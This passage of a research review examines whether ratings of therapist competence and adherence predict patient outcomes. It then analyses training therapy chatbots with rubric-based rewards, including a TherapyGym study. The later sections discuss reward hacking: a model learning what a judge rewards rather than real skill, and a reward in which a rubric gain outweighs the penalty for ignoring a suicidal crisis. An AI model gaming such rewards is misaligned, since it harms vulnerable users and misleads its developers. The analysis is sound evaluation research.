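Power and colleagues reviewed a much larger set of studies, again of adults. They included only studies in which trained observers had rated recordings or transcripts of real sessions, and excluded ratings by patients or therapists and ratings of role plays. They also separated studies that accounted for which patients shared a therapist (hierarchical) from those that did not.

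| Rating | Analysis | Samples | Patients | Correlation (95% confidence interval) | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence | Ignores therapist | 37 | 2,015 | 0.06 (−0.03 to 0.16) | Moderate |
| Competence | Ignores therapist | 32 | 4,082 | 0.17 (0.07 to 0.26) | Moderate |
| Integrity | Ignores therapist | 4 | 538 | 0.15 (0.06 to 0.23) | High |
| Adherence | Hierarchical | 8 | 653 | 0.04 (−0.18 to 0.25) | Very low |
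| Competence | Hierarchical | 7 | 517 | 0.03 (−0.15 to 0.21) | Low |
| Integrity | Hierarchical | 3 | 405 | 0.23 (0.01 to 0.43) | Low |

Power and colleagues conclude that competence and integrity are associated with better outcomes. Integrity appears to have the strongest support, since its link to outcomes is significant in both kinds of analysis and one of them has the only "high" grade in the table.

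The "high" grade for integrity is less impressive than it sounds. It comes from GRADE, a system for judging how far to trust a body of evidence, which normally starts non-randomised studies at "low" when the question is whether a treatment works. Power and colleagues started every comparison at "high" because most of the studies had rated sessions rigorously. They then marked it down if the results disagreed, the estimates were imprecise, or unfavourable results seemed to be missing. Integrity stayed at "high" mainly because four samples had similar results, but those samples could all share a flaw, such as easy patients who raised both the ratings and the outcomes.

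It is also unclear what the integrity studies measured. Integrity is supposed to cover adherence, competence and distinctness from other treatments, but some researchers gave the name to a score that combined only adherence and competence, while others used the same kind of score and did not call it integrity. Power and colleagues had to sort studies largely by these labels, so a different choice of words could have moved a study to another row of the table. With three or four samples per row, one such move could change the result. Power and colleagues call the integrity findings preliminary.

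### Patients who share a therapist

The correlation between rated competence and patient outcomes falls from 0.17 to 0.03 in studies that take account of the therapist. Suppose one therapist scores well on the CTRS and is also unusually good at giving people hope, and her 20 patients all do well. An ordinary correlation treats them as 20 separate pieces of evidence that competence helps patients, even though the hope might explain why they all recovered. A hierarchical analysis allows for one therapist's patients doing better than another's for reasons unrelated to the rating.

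The more serious danger in ignoring the therapist is mistaking the therapist's other qualities for competence. Ignoring the therapist also makes a result look more precise than it is, though usually not by much. Power and colleagues cite an estimate that differences between therapists account for about 5% of the variance in outcomes. With that estimate, 90 patients divided among 16 therapists provide about as much information as 73 independent patients, by the formula used earlier for messages from the same user.

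The seven hierarchical samples do not rule out a true correlation of 0.17, because they contain only 517 patients and their confidence interval extends to 0.21. They also differed from the other studies in ways unrelated to grouping. Three of the seven had adjusted for the alliance, compared with an eighth of the rest, and three had a high risk of bias, compared with none of the rest. Either difference could have lowered the correlation. The review's main finding about competence therefore rests on studies that did not account for which therapist treated which patient, and the studies that did are too few to confirm or refute it.

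### Which disorders and treatments

Power and colleagues also divided the studies by disorder and by treatment. For adherence, neither made a significant difference. For competence, both did.

| Group of studies | Samples | Correlation of competence with outcome (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety disorders | 5 | 0.34 (0.00 to 0.60) |
| Depression | 10 | 0.25 (0.06 to 0.43) |
| Mixed problems | 9 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.33) |
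| Trauma | 4 | 0.06 (−0.35 to 0.45) |
| Substance use | 4 | −0.11 (−0.36 to 0.14) |
| Cognitive therapy | 4 | 0.37 (0.15 to 0.55) |
| CBT | 13 | 0.21 (0.07 to 0.34) |
| Psychodynamic therapy | 3 | 0.16 (−0.84 to 0.91) |
| Motivational interviewing | 2 | 0.01 (−0.17 to 0.18) |
| Emotion-focused therapy | 3 | −0.05 (−0.49 to 0.42) |

The figure for anxiety disorders is higher than the correlation of 0.28 between alliance and outcome that Fluckiger (2018) found across 295 studies. It does not depend on the result from Frankfurt and Freiburg, which is not in Power and colleagues' list of included studies. It is therefore separate evidence that competence matters in treating anxiety, though it suggests that competence explains about 12% of the variance in outcomes, not 48%. Even the 12% is a rough estimate, because the interval runs from 0.00 to 0.60.

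The estimates for depression and for CBT are more solid, and both are lower than those of Zarafonitis-Mueller and colleagues. The correlation is 0.25 for depression, compared with their 0.38, and 0.21 for CBT, compared with their 0.24.

Power and colleagues suggest that competence matters more in CBT because therapists have many complicated techniques to deliver. A therapist who helps a patient test a frightening belief, while remaining warm and collaborative, has more to get wrong than one whose main task is to express empathy. This is plausible, but the studies cannot separate the effect of the treatment from that of the disorder, because researchers mostly studied CBT with anxious and depressed patients and emotion-focused therapy with traumatised ones. If competence is less closely related to outcome in traumatised patients, whatever the treatment, that alone could explain the weaker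 link in emotion-focused therapy.

Most of the integrity samples came from treatments for substance use, the one disorder in the table where higher competence went with slightly worse outcomes. This conflicts with the integrity findings, because competence is supposed to be part of integrity. With samples this small, chance could easily explain the conflict, but it is another reason not to rely much on the 0.23.

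### Trainees and clinics

Trials usually select and supervise their therapists closely, so the therapists may differ little in skill. Ordinary services should have a wider range of skill. Branson, Shafran and Myles (2015), in *Investigating the relationship between competence and patient outcome with CBT*, followed 43 therapists on a year-long course at the University of Reading, part of an English programme to expand access to psychological treatment. Each trainee chose three recordings to be marked on the CTS-R, and the researchers had outcomes for 1,247 of the trainees' patients.

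Therapists' average CTS-R scores correlated with the measures of patients' progress at between 0.07 and 0.27, and none of the correlations was significant. The researchers also found no significant effect, linear or curved, in models that took account of the therapist. With only 43 therapists, a correlation has to reach about 0.30 to be significant, so these results are weaker evidence of no link than the sample of 1,247 patients might suggest.

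Branson and colleagues then compared the patients of the four highest-rated therapists, who averaged 48 out of 72, with those of the four lowest-rated, who averaged 29, below the pass mark of 36. Among the top four's patients, 164 had a reliable improvement in anxiety (too large to put down to measurement error), compared with the 143 expected if ratings were unrelated to outcomes. Among the bottom four's patients, eight became reliably more anxious, compared with about four expected. Depression outcomes did not differ significantly between the two groups.

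If this result holds up, ratings would be more useful for finding the few therapists who need help than for ranking the many in between. But it may not, because none of the study's three hypotheses concerned the extremes, and the test treated every patient as independent, which is the mistake that hierarchical analysis is meant to avoid. One therapist with an unlucky caseload could account for all four extra deteriorations.

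Bergvall and colleagues rated therapists' competence in a role play before the therapists treated any patients for the study, so a cooperative patient could not have raised a therapist's score. Patients improved a good deal, with average PHQ-9 scores falling from 14.6 to 8.8, but therapists' competence did not predict how much each patient improved. Observers' ratings of adherence in the fifth session did not predict outcomes either. When therapists or patients rated adherence, two links to outcomes were statistically significant, but Bergvall and colleagues call both negligible. With 85 patients and 23 therapists, the study was probably too small to detect a correlation of 0.17.

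Higher competence ratings have sometimes gone with worse outcomes. *Adherence, Competence, and Alliance as Predictors of Long-term Outcomes* (Bjaastad, Gjestad and colleagues, 2023) describes the team's earlier findings from Norwegian clinics that treated anxious children aged 8 to 15. Higher adherence went with better results at the end of treatment, but higher competence went with worse ones. Among therapists with formal CBT training, however, higher competence went with better results. Only seven of the 17 therapists had that training, so this exception may reflect a few individuals. The paper also cites a study of children aged 7 to 14 that found no link between either rating and outcomes.

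Dagnan and colleagues examined a trial for adults with intellectual disabilities and depression. It compared behavioural activation, which helps people do more of what they find rewarding, with guided self-help. A single score for session quality, combining adherence and competence, did not predict depression afterwards. The effect of quality differed between the two treatments, but the difference was barely significant and came from an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance. They report that better sessions were associated with better outcomes in behavioural activation and worse outcomes in guided self-help. But higher scores on the outcome scale mean more depression, so the coefficients in their table imply the reverse. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the finding can't help decide which treatment needs the more skilful therapist.

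Studies from 2025 have not made the link between ratings and outcomes much clearer. In *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy*, Schünemann, Jansen and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 50 studies that compared humanistic therapies, which emphasise an empathic relationship, with other therapies. They expected the humanistic therapies to do worse where researchers had not ensured adherence. They found no such effect on symptoms, but their measure was crude. A treatment counted as adherent only if the report described it in detail and outside raters had checked its delivery, so a trial whose therapists delivered the treatment poorly could get the same code as one that only documented it poorly. Observers in Calloway and colleagues' 2025 study rated individual sessions, but as noted earlier, their ratings were not associated with later changes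 in depression.

### How much the record supports

In adults, competence probably has a small link with outcome and adherence has almost none. This ranking is uncertain because Power and colleagues' confidence intervals for the two overlap. It is credible mainly because Webb and colleagues, Zarafonitis-Mueller and colleagues, and Power and colleagues all estimated a stronger link for competence, although they drew on some of the same studies. In young people the order is reversed, though the evidence on competence is thinner. The link with competence looks strongest in cognitive therapies for anxiety and depression, where competence may account for about 5% to 10% of the variance in outcomes. Studies have found no link in motivational interviewing, but only two samples tested it.

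Because of these differences, evidence that a scale predicts outcomes in one treatment doesn't establish that a similar scale is valid for another. An AI developer who adapts a clinical scale to score a chatbot can't assume it is valid either. To detect a correlation between scores and outcomes as small as 0.17, the developer would need outcome data from about 270 users, and a new sample for each kind of problem where they wanted to rely on the scores.

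## Explaining why ratings predict outcomes weakly

A weak correlation can have several causes that call for different remedies. Hiring more raters will help if the raters are inconsistent, but not if the scale gives points for things that don't help patients, because more raters would only measure those things more precisely.

### Unreliable ratings

Random error in either measure pulls a correlation towards zero, an effect that statisticians call attenuation:

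observed r = true r × √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the outcome measure)

Suppose competence and outcome truly correlate at 0.30, one rater's reliability is 0.59, as in the original study of the CTRS, and the symptom questionnaire's is 0.80. Researchers would then observe a correlation of about 0.21, which is 0.30 × √(0.59 × 0.80).

The formula can also estimate the true correlation from an observed one. It would raise the average of 0.17 that Power and colleagues found for competence to about 0.25. The correction is larger if the score is meant to measure a therapist's general skill, because one or two sessions are a poor sample of it. In Newcastle, scores from two tapes with two examiners each had a reliability of 0.31, which would reduce a true correlation of 0.30 to about 0.15.

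Unreliable ratings can't explain the weak correlation between adherence and outcomes. Unreliability would reduce a true correlation of 0.30 to the observed 0.06 only if the ratings had a reliability of about 0.05, and raters of adherence agree far better than that.

If unreliable ratings were the main problem, studies with better measurement should find stronger correlations between ratings and outcomes. Power and colleagues suggest that this is happening, since the earliest meta-analysis found almost no correlation and later ones found small correlations. Newer studies more often sample sessions at random and use two raters. But they also test treatments written for particular disorders, so better ratings may not fully explain the stronger correlations.

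### Therapists who differ too little

The close selection and supervision of therapists in trials can also weaken the correlation, because a study can't find that bad therapy harms patients if nobody in it gives bad therapy. If u is the spread of skill in the study divided by the spread among therapists in general, the correlation becomes

restricted r = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

Halving the spread reduces a correlation of 0.30 to about 0.16. It also lowers the ratings' reliability from 0.59 in the wider group to about 0.26. Together, these effects would produce an observed correlation of about 0.07, the average Webb and colleagues reported for competence. This shows only that their data could hide a moderate effect.

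If restricted range explains the weak links between ratings and outcomes, the links should be stronger among trainees and in ordinary clinics. Branson and colleagues did not find this among trainees, nor did Bergvall and colleagues among clinicians, though both studies had few therapists. Trainees' competence may also vary less than expected. In *Relationships Among Patients' Interpersonal Behaviors in Sessions*, Maaß, Witthöft and colleagues (2025) studied 67 trainees in Mainz, whose competence scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.6 on a scale of 0 to 6.

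Even a full range of therapists might not differ much in their results. Power and colleagues cite an estimate that therapists account for 5% of the variance in outcomes. If that is right, no lasting quality of a therapist can correlate with patients' outcomes at more than √0.05, or about 0.22. A scale that captured everything that makes one therapist more effective than another, with a reliability of 0.59, would correlate with outcomes at only about 0.17.

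That ceiling is uncertain. In Bergvall and colleagues' Stockholm study, differences between therapists accounted for 17% of the variance in PHQ-9 scores, with a confidence interval from 7% to 36%. At 17%, the ceiling would be 0.41. The ceiling also applies only to lasting differences between therapists, but a therapist may be more competent with one patient than with another.

### Patients who make therapists look skilled

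If cooperative or already improving patients raise their therapists' ratings, competence will seem to predict recovery even if it has no effect. Unlike unreliability and restricted range, this problem makes the correlation too large, so the true effect of competence may be even smaller than the weak link suggests.

Adjusting for how ill patients were at the start may not remove the bias. In the addiction study by Imel and colleagues, a patient's motivation consistently predicted the therapist's ratings, but the initial severity of the addiction did not.

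Maaß and colleagues tried to work out whether therapists' competence affects patients' behaviour, the reverse, or both. They studied 114 patients who had up to 20 sessions of CBT for depression. In sessions 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17, independent raters scored the therapist's competence and the patient's behaviour, such as showing interest and being friendly. The researchers used a cross-lagged panel analysis to separate each patient's usual level from the ups and downs around it, and then tested whether a rise in one score predicted a later rise in the other.

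Patients who generally behaved more positively tended to have therapists with higher competence scores, with a correlation of 0.47. The patient and therapist scores were also correlated within the same session, at 0.29 to 0.49. But neither score predicted the other score four sessions later. The patient may have affected the therapist, or the therapist the patient, in a way that faded within four weeks. The raters' judgement of one may also have influenced their judgement of the other, since they scored both from the same recording. Maaß and colleagues suggest having different people score the patient and the therapist.

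They also cite a study of hypochondriasis in which patients' behaviour explained up to 13% of the variance in outcomes, a correlation of about 0.36. If that figure and the 0.47 applied to the same patients, competence ratings would correlate with outcomes at 0.47 × 0.36, or about 0.17, even if competence had no effect on outcomes. A correlation of 0.17 could therefore mean that the scale captures everything that makes some therapists more effective, or that competence has no effect.

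Using ratings from early in treatment reduces the problem, because patients haven't had much time to improve. *It's not just the Therapist*, a study of multisystemic therapy (an intensive treatment for teenagers with serious behaviour problems and their families), compares adherence ratings from the first month with averages over the whole treatment. The odds ratio for the teenager still living at home at the end was 1.49 with the whole-treatment averages and 1.69 with the first-month ratings, where 1 would mean no link. The corresponding figures were 1.78 and 1.79 for being in school or work, and 1.33 and 1.28 for avoiding arrest. Improvement during treatment therefore can't explain much of the link, though some families being more cooperative from the first day still could.

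A better test is to raise the competence of randomly chosen therapists. The data from Mainz come from a trial that did this. All the therapists had supervision about every fourth session, but half also received written feedback on their competence scores, with suggestions for improvement. From session 5 onwards, their competence ratings were 0.55 to 0.88 standard deviations higher than the other group's. But their patients' depression did not improve more than that of the other group's patients, and neither did the relationship between patient and therapist.

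The trial was too small to provide strong evidence that competence doesn't affect outcomes. Even if the whole correlation of 0.17 were causal, a rise in competence as large as the trial's would improve outcomes by only about 0.13 standard deviations, and reliably detecting that would take about 1,900 patients. The competence scores may also exaggerate how much the therapists improved, because the psychologists who rated the sessions also wrote the feedback and knew which therapists had received it.

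### Therapists who adapt to each patient

Stiles, Honos-Webb and Surko (1998) argue in *Responsiveness in Psychotherapy* that correlations are a poor guide to whether a technique works, because therapists and patients constantly adjust to each other ("responsiveness"). If a therapist gives every patient the right amount of a technique, no patient does badly for lack of it, and the amount will not predict who recovers. Responsiveness therefore systematically removes the correlation researchers are looking for, rather than just adding noise.

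Matching the amount of treatment to each patient's needs can even reverse the correlation. For example, three patients with phobias of increasing severity might need two, six and ten practice exercises. If they get all the exercises they need, they improve by 11, 9 and 7 points, and each missing exercise reduces the improvement by one point. A therapist who judges their needs correctly gives the most exercises to the patient who improves least, so the correlation between exercises and improvement is −1. Yet if the therapist had given everyone only two exercises, the third patient would have ended up one point worse instead of seven points better.

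Stiles and colleagues describe evidence that therapists adapt in this way. In a study of two treatments for depression, therapists focused more on feelings and relationships with patients who became overinvolved with other people. In the cognitive-behavioural treatment, they used more cognitive and behavioural techniques with patients who kept their distance. The overinvolved and distant patients had about equally good outcomes, despite getting different mixtures of techniques.

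This explanation can fit almost any result, which is a weakness. Stiles and colleagues accept that responsiveness can produce positive, negative or zero correlations, and note that researchers often invoke it only after a technique has failed to predict outcomes. In *The Responsiveness Problem in Psychotherapy*, Kramer and Stiles (2015) reviewed 178 works that cited the 1998 paper and judged that 120 acknowledged the problem without proposing a way to deal with it.

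One testable prediction of the theory is that measures of how much of a technique the therapist used (adherence) should predict outcomes poorly, while ratings of whether the therapist did the right thing at the right time (competence) should predict them better. For adults, competence appears to predict outcomes better than adherence. However, raters who judge whether a choice was right are also more easily swayed by how well the patient seems to be doing, so reverse causation would produce the same pattern. In young people, adherence predicted outcomes at least as well as competence. Stiles and colleagues could reply that more of a technique is better when therapists provide too little of it, but this reply would need evidence that these therapists provided too little.

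The responsiveness explanation also depends on therapists judging patients' needs well. The anxious therapists whom Wade and Waller describe do respond to their patients, but badly, because they overestimate how fragile the patients are.

### Following the manual too closely

A therapist can also use the prescribed methods too much. Studies that Collyer and colleagues review suggest that how much is too much depends on the patient. In one, higher adherence went with worse outcomes among patients with low motivation, but made no difference among motivated ones. In another, strong adherence went with worse outcomes when the patient and therapist had a poor relationship. *Challenging rigidity in Anorexia*, a review of treatment and training for eating disorders, concludes from such findings that applying a therapy rigidly is ineffective at best and possibly harmful.

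Poor progress in treatment could also cause high adherence. A therapist whose patient sits in silence may fall back on the manual because nothing else is working. High adherence would then be a sign that treatment was already failing.

*Treatment Adherence, Competence, and Outcome in Individual and Family Therapy* reports more detailed results from 437 rated sessions with 136 teenagers, adjusted for the quality of the relationship with the therapist. Teenagers' aggression and rule-breaking fell most when adherence was highest, while anxiety and low mood fell most when adherence was intermediate. If this is right, no single level of adherence is best for both kinds of problem, and a linear correlation would miss much of the link between adherence and changes in anxiety and mood.

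An average adherence score can also hide flexibility. *Treatment adherence* (Owen and Hilsenroth, 2014) distinguishes variation across one client's sessions from variation between clients and between therapists. A therapist who scores 3 in every session has the same average as one who alternates between 1 and 5. The second therapist may be inconsistent, or may be adapting to the client, for example by setting the manual aside in the week the client's father died.

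### The alliance and interpersonal skill

The scales may also measure something that matters less than the alliance between patient and therapist. Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2018), in *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy*, describe an influential definition of the alliance that has three parts: agreement on goals, agreement on the tasks of therapy, and a personal bond. Patients often rate the alliance themselves, using statements such as "My therapist and I respect each other".

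The alliance correlates more strongly with outcome (0.28) than competence does (0.17), and its correlation is fairly consistent. Only 2% of the results were negative, and the correlation was also 0.28 for therapy over the internet. Patients who feel better might rate both their therapist and their symptoms more favourably, but Flückiger and colleagues found similar correlations whoever rated the alliance.

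Patients may still form a better alliance because treatment is helping them. Wade and Waller cite a meta-analysis of 20 studies of eating disorders, in which early improvement predicted a stronger early alliance (standardised coefficient 0.19) and a stronger alliance predicted later improvement (0.13). Another meta-analysis, covering several disorders, found that alliance and symptoms each predicted the other within the first seven sessions. The 0.28 therefore probably overstates how much the alliance helps patients, though the alliance does seem to help somewhat.

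*The Temporal Associations of Therapeutic Alliance and Manual Adherence* reports no relation between the alliance and symptom change in CBT for depression. The paper suggests that a good alliance may be necessary but not enough. If all the therapists in a study are empathetic, small differences in the alliance may not matter, which would be another case of restricted range.

*Modified Alliance-Focused Training with Doubling as an integrative approach* (Gumz, Kästner and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned trial that will test more directly whether a better alliance improves outcomes. The trial will randomly assign 120 trainee therapists to their usual training or to training in how to notice and repair strains in the relationship with patients. Its main outcomes are depression and dropout among 240 patients, whereas most earlier studies of therapist training measured only the therapists'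 skills. But a trial of this size can reliably detect a difference in depression only if it is at least about a third of a standard deviation. If the training improved the alliance by half a standard deviation and the whole 0.28 correlation between alliance and outcome were causal, the expected difference would be about 0.14 standard deviations, which is too small for the trial to detect reliably.

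Another possibility is that outcomes depend on a therapist's interpersonal skill, especially with difficult patients. Timothy Anderson and colleagues tested this by showing therapists short videos of difficult patients and asking them to respond aloud. Raters scored the responses for qualities such as empathy, warmth and persuasiveness, and the patients of higher-scoring therapists tended to improve more. Because every therapist responds to the same videos, none can score well just by having cooperative patients. Bergvall and colleagues' role plays had much the same advantage, but CTS-R scores from them did not predict outcomes. This contrast suggests that the CTS-R measures the wrong skills, but it comes from comparing two small groups of therapists in different countries.

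### Which explanations apply to AI

Some of these explanations mean that the problem is in the test and the scale can stay as it is, while others mean that the scale needs changing. The table also suggests how far each explanation is likely to apply to scores of AI replies.

| Explanation | What it implies about the scale | Does it apply to scores of AI replies? |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable ratings | Sound, but needs more raters or sessions | Yes, especially to ratings by experts |
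| Restricted range | Sound, but needs a wider range of therapists | Yes, if all the replies come from good models |
| Small differences between therapists | Sound, but can never predict much | Probably, since a few replies are a small part of a user's life |
| Cooperative patients | Partly measures the patient | Yes for whole conversations, but not when comparing replies to the same message |
| Responsiveness | Misleading if it counts techniques, better if it judges their fit | Yes, for any count of what a reply contains |
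| Rigid adherence | Rewards the right methods beyond the point where they help | Yes, for rubrics that add points for every item |
| Alliance or interpersonal skill | Measures the wrong thing | Possibly, though users may form a different kind of bond with a chatbot |

Unreliability alone could make a useful rating of AI look like a weak predictor of outcomes. When Jafari and colleagues averaged three psychiatrists' ratings of boundaries, the average had a reliability of only 0.22. With ratings that unreliable and a symptom questionnaire as the outcome, a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as 0.13.

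Responsiveness could badly mislead developers. A chatbot that works well will suggest a crisis line mostly to users who are in danger, and those users will on average fare worse than other users. A developer who looked only at the correlation between these suggestions and outcomes might conclude that mentioning crisis lines harms people.

Users' ratings of the alliance would be a flawed replacement for competence ratings, because a user may feel a strong bond with a chatbot that always agrees. Wade and Waller warn that patients and therapists can like each other at the expense of working together on the problem, which makes the patient unlikely to change. A measure for chatbots should therefore keep the questions about goals and tasks, and not rely on those about the bond.

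### An experiment to tell them apart

A developer can test these explanations more cleanly than a clinic can, because it can change how a chatbot behaves and randomly assign users to different versions. One design would use four versions of a chatbot for people with mild depression. Two would score high on a competence rubric and two moderately. Within each pair, one version would work harder to agree on goals and tasks with the user. All four would have to be safe, which limits how low the moderate scores could go.

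Users would complete a symptom questionnaire before they started and again eight weeks later, even if they had stopped using the chatbot. Raters who didn't know which version produced each conversation would check that the conversations differed as intended. With 800 users, each comparison would be between two groups of 400 and could reliably detect a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations.

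If users of the high-scoring versions recovered more, the rubric would be measuring something that helps, and a weak correlation in ordinary use would probably be due to flaws in the test. If the versions did equally well, but higher-scoring conversations within each version still went with better recovery, cooperative users would be the likely reason. If only the effort to agree on goals and tasks made a difference, the rubric would be measuring the wrong thing. Better results from the moderate versions would suggest that the high-scoring ones were too rigid, but the developer would need to test a third level of competence to confirm that outcomes peak in the middle.

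Responsiveness needs a separate comparison, between a chatbot and a version of it that can't use a particular technique. If users of the restricted version fare worse, the technique matters, even if the amount of it never predicts recovery. If they fare no worse, the result would be hard to interpret. Stiles and colleagues describe an experiment in which interviewers used four contrasting styles with mothers of children referred to a clinic. The mothers provided very similar amounts of information and feeling with every style, because they and the interviewers adjusted to each other. A chatbot that can't ask questions might likewise get the same information by other means, so the developer would have to read the conversations to find out what it did instead.

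## Using ratings as the reward for training a model

Training a model on ratings takes thousands of them, far more than a panel of clinicians could supply, so developers write their standards down and have a judge apply them. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, did this for about 20,000 medical questions. For each question, a language model worked from a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria. A criterion was worth 1.0 if it was essential, 0.7 if important and 0.3 if optional, and avoiding a common mistake was worth 0.9. The model in training then wrote 16 answers to each question, and a judge decided which criteria each answer met. The reward was the share of the available weight that the answer earned:

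r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if not. Reinforcement learning then made answers with above-average rewards more likely.

Gunjal and colleagues also trained models on part of HealthBench and tested them on 1,000 other conversations from it. A model whose judge marked answers from 1 to 10 scored 23.9%. The score rose to 31.7% when the judge had a reference answer and to 35.9% when it had criteria. HealthBench also scores answers against criteria, so the test favours models trained with them. In the main experiments, a fixed list of general criteria worked less well than criteria written for each question, so using the same 11 CTRS items for every patient may work less well than writing criteria for each one.

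### A small rubric in training

Under the rubric for the lettings agent who feared the phone, a reply could earn ten points for good steps and lost five for recommending email. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a version of the formula for such rubrics in which a reply earns the weight of a bad step by leaving it out, so the total weight is 15. The complete reply earns all 15 points, and the tailored reply, which leaves out the script, earns 13. Suppose the model also writes two other replies, one with only reassurance and advice to see a doctor, and one with the same content plus a recommendation to stick to email.

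| Reply | Reward | Difference from the average of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 15/15 = 1.00 | +0.35 |
| Tailored | 13/15 = 0.87 | +0.22 |
| Reassurance and a doctor | 8/15 = 0.53 | −0.12 |
| The same, plus email | 3/15 = 0.20 | −0.45 |

At this stage the rubric is useful, because training makes both of the better replies more likely and steers the model away from email. Later, when nearly every reply resembles one of the top two, a group might contain two of each. The average reward is then 0.93, the tailored reply falls 0.07 below it, and training starts to make the reply that would have helped him most less likely. Some versions of the method also divide each difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The tailored reply would then go from +0.70 in the first group to −1 in the second, so training would discourage it more strongly in the second group than it encouraged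 it in the first.

If every reply to a prompt gets the same reward, the differences between rewards are zero, so the model learns nothing from that prompt. This can be a problem with coarse scores. *The Thinking Therapist* (2025) describes a small therapy model whose developers planned to use judges' scores as the reward but gave up after training repeatedly failed. They blamed the model's size and the difficulty of getting a smooth reward signal.

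### TherapyGym

In *TherapyGym*, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) trained a model using CTRS ratings as the reward. Language models played the patients, using written profiles. One profile describes a man who gets excited about building a website, loses confidence when he gets stuck, and believes he is worthless unless other people approve of him. Each session had ten messages, five from each side.

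Before training anything, Huang and colleagues tested whether a judge could apply the scale. Seven language models played the therapist in 116 sessions, and two CBT-trained clinicians, both co-authors, scored the sessions without knowing which model had produced them. Both scored 23 of the sessions, and each of the rest was scored by just one. The table gives their agreement as Krippendorff's α, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It also gives rank correlations, which measure only whether two raters put the sessions in the same order.

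| CTRS item | Agreement between clinicians (α) | Rank correlation between clinicians | Rank correlation of judge with clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Feedback | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Understanding | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Interpersonal effectiveness | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Collaboration | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Pacing and use of time | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Guided discovery | 0.23 | 0.54 | Not reported |
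| Key cognitions or behaviours | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Strategy for change | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Application of techniques | 0.35 | 0.35 | Not reported |
| Homework | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

The judge was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted with the scale's anchors and examples of each skill. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.56 with the clinicians' ratings, about the same as the clinicians' average correlation with each other (0.58). But the 116 sessions came from seven models of quite different ability. In training, the judge has to rank four sessions between the same model and the same patient, which differ much less in quality. If their spread were half as wide, the correlation would fall to about 0.32, according to the formula for restricted range.

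The trained model was Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. It went through 280 updates, each based on 16 patients and four sessions per patient, totaling 17,920 sessions. The run took less than four and a half hours and cost about $700, most of it for the judge. A clinician who spent ten minutes rating each session would have needed nearly 3,000 hours.

Afterwards the two clinicians scored 20 sessions by the original model and 20 by the trained one, again without knowing which was which. Average skill rose from 0.15 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the usual scale of 0 to 6, that is 0.9 to 3.4 per item, which puts the trained model between the CTS-R pass mark of 3 and the 3.6 that CBT trials usually require. The average rate of safety violations fell from 0.38 to 0.20. An outside clinician who scored ten sessions of each kind found a similar rise in skill, from 0.19 to 0.69.

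Clinicians saw the improvement too, so the model had not just learned the judge's quirks. Huang and colleagues also tested whether adding CBT jargon would raise the judge's scores. They inserted enough into 320 sessions to more than triple the number of CBT terms, and the scores fell slightly.

However, the original model had an unusually low starting point. Its instructions were only to be a professional CBT therapist and to be colloquial and concise, with no mention of an agenda or homework. When Huang and colleagues used the judge's feedback to rewrite the instructions, without training the model, its average on all 11 items rose from 0.20 to 0.47, compared with 0.61 after training. Better instructions alone could therefore produce about two-thirds of the gain, so much of what looks like new skill may be the model learning what the judge rewards.

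### Leaving out guided discovery

Only nine of the 11 items counted towards the reward. Huang and colleagues dropped guided discovery and the application of CBT techniques because the clinicians' agreement on them was 0.35 or lower. This was sensible, since training on a score that raters can't agree on may mostly reward noise.

But 23 sessions are too few to tell whether agreement was really higher on one item than on another. The interval around guided discovery's 0.23 runs from about −0.2 to 0.7, which includes the 0.37 for interpersonal effectiveness, an item that stayed in the reward. The choice of statistic also matters, because training compares sessions with the same patient and so depends mainly on whether raters put sessions in the right order. By rank correlation, the clinicians agreed better on guided discovery than on understanding, interpersonal effectiveness or strategy for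 change, all of which stayed in the reward.

Dropping these items removes two of the most distinctive parts of CBT. Fairburn and Cooper had already complained that the CTRS measures a style of running sessions more than the procedures that help. When guided discovery isn't scored, a model can earn full reward while doing the patient's thinking for them. In one session that Huang and colleagues present as an improvement, the trained model tells the patient that they are catastrophising and assuming the worst without evidence, which Young and Beck would probably call persuasion. In another, it asks what happened right after the patient thought that something had to be perfect, which is much closer to what earns a high score on the scale.

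The judge's scores suggest that leaving two items out of the reward did no harm. Guided discovery rose from 0.11 to 0.75 and the application of techniques from 0.07 to 0.63. The skills may develop together, or the judge may have a halo effect and mark every item up once a session seems well organised. Huang and colleagues also ran the judge on 133 public transcripts of motivational interviewing, and it gave the good sessions higher marks than the bad ones on all 11 items of a scale written for a different treatment. Good counsellors of any school may share some of these skills, but a halo effect would produce the same pattern. Clinicians' ratings of the two unrewarded items could have shown which explanation was right for the trained model, but Huang and colleagues report clinicians' ratings only for the nine rewarded items.

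### What one safety violation costs

The judge also looked for four kinds of safety violation: giving advice about medication, and failing to address a crisis, abuse or serious trouble with daily life. The reward for a session was

R = Σ (scoreᵢ / 6) − 0.1 × V

where the sum covers the nine items and V is the number of kinds of violation that the judge found. One extra point on one item is worth 1/6, or about 0.17, while a violation costs 0.1. A session that ignored a suicidal crisis would therefore come out ahead if it gained a single point for homework.

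Huang and colleagues may not have used exactly the formula they printed. They also describe the reward as a weighted average, and report that a penalty of 0.2 often made it negative early in training. A sum would be unlikely to go negative that often, because the original model typically earned about 1.4 for skill and could lose at most 0.8. If they averaged the nine items, each point adds only 1/54 to the reward, and a violation cancels about five points. That penalty is more sensible, but a model could still make up for missing a crisis by setting a perfect agenda instead of none.

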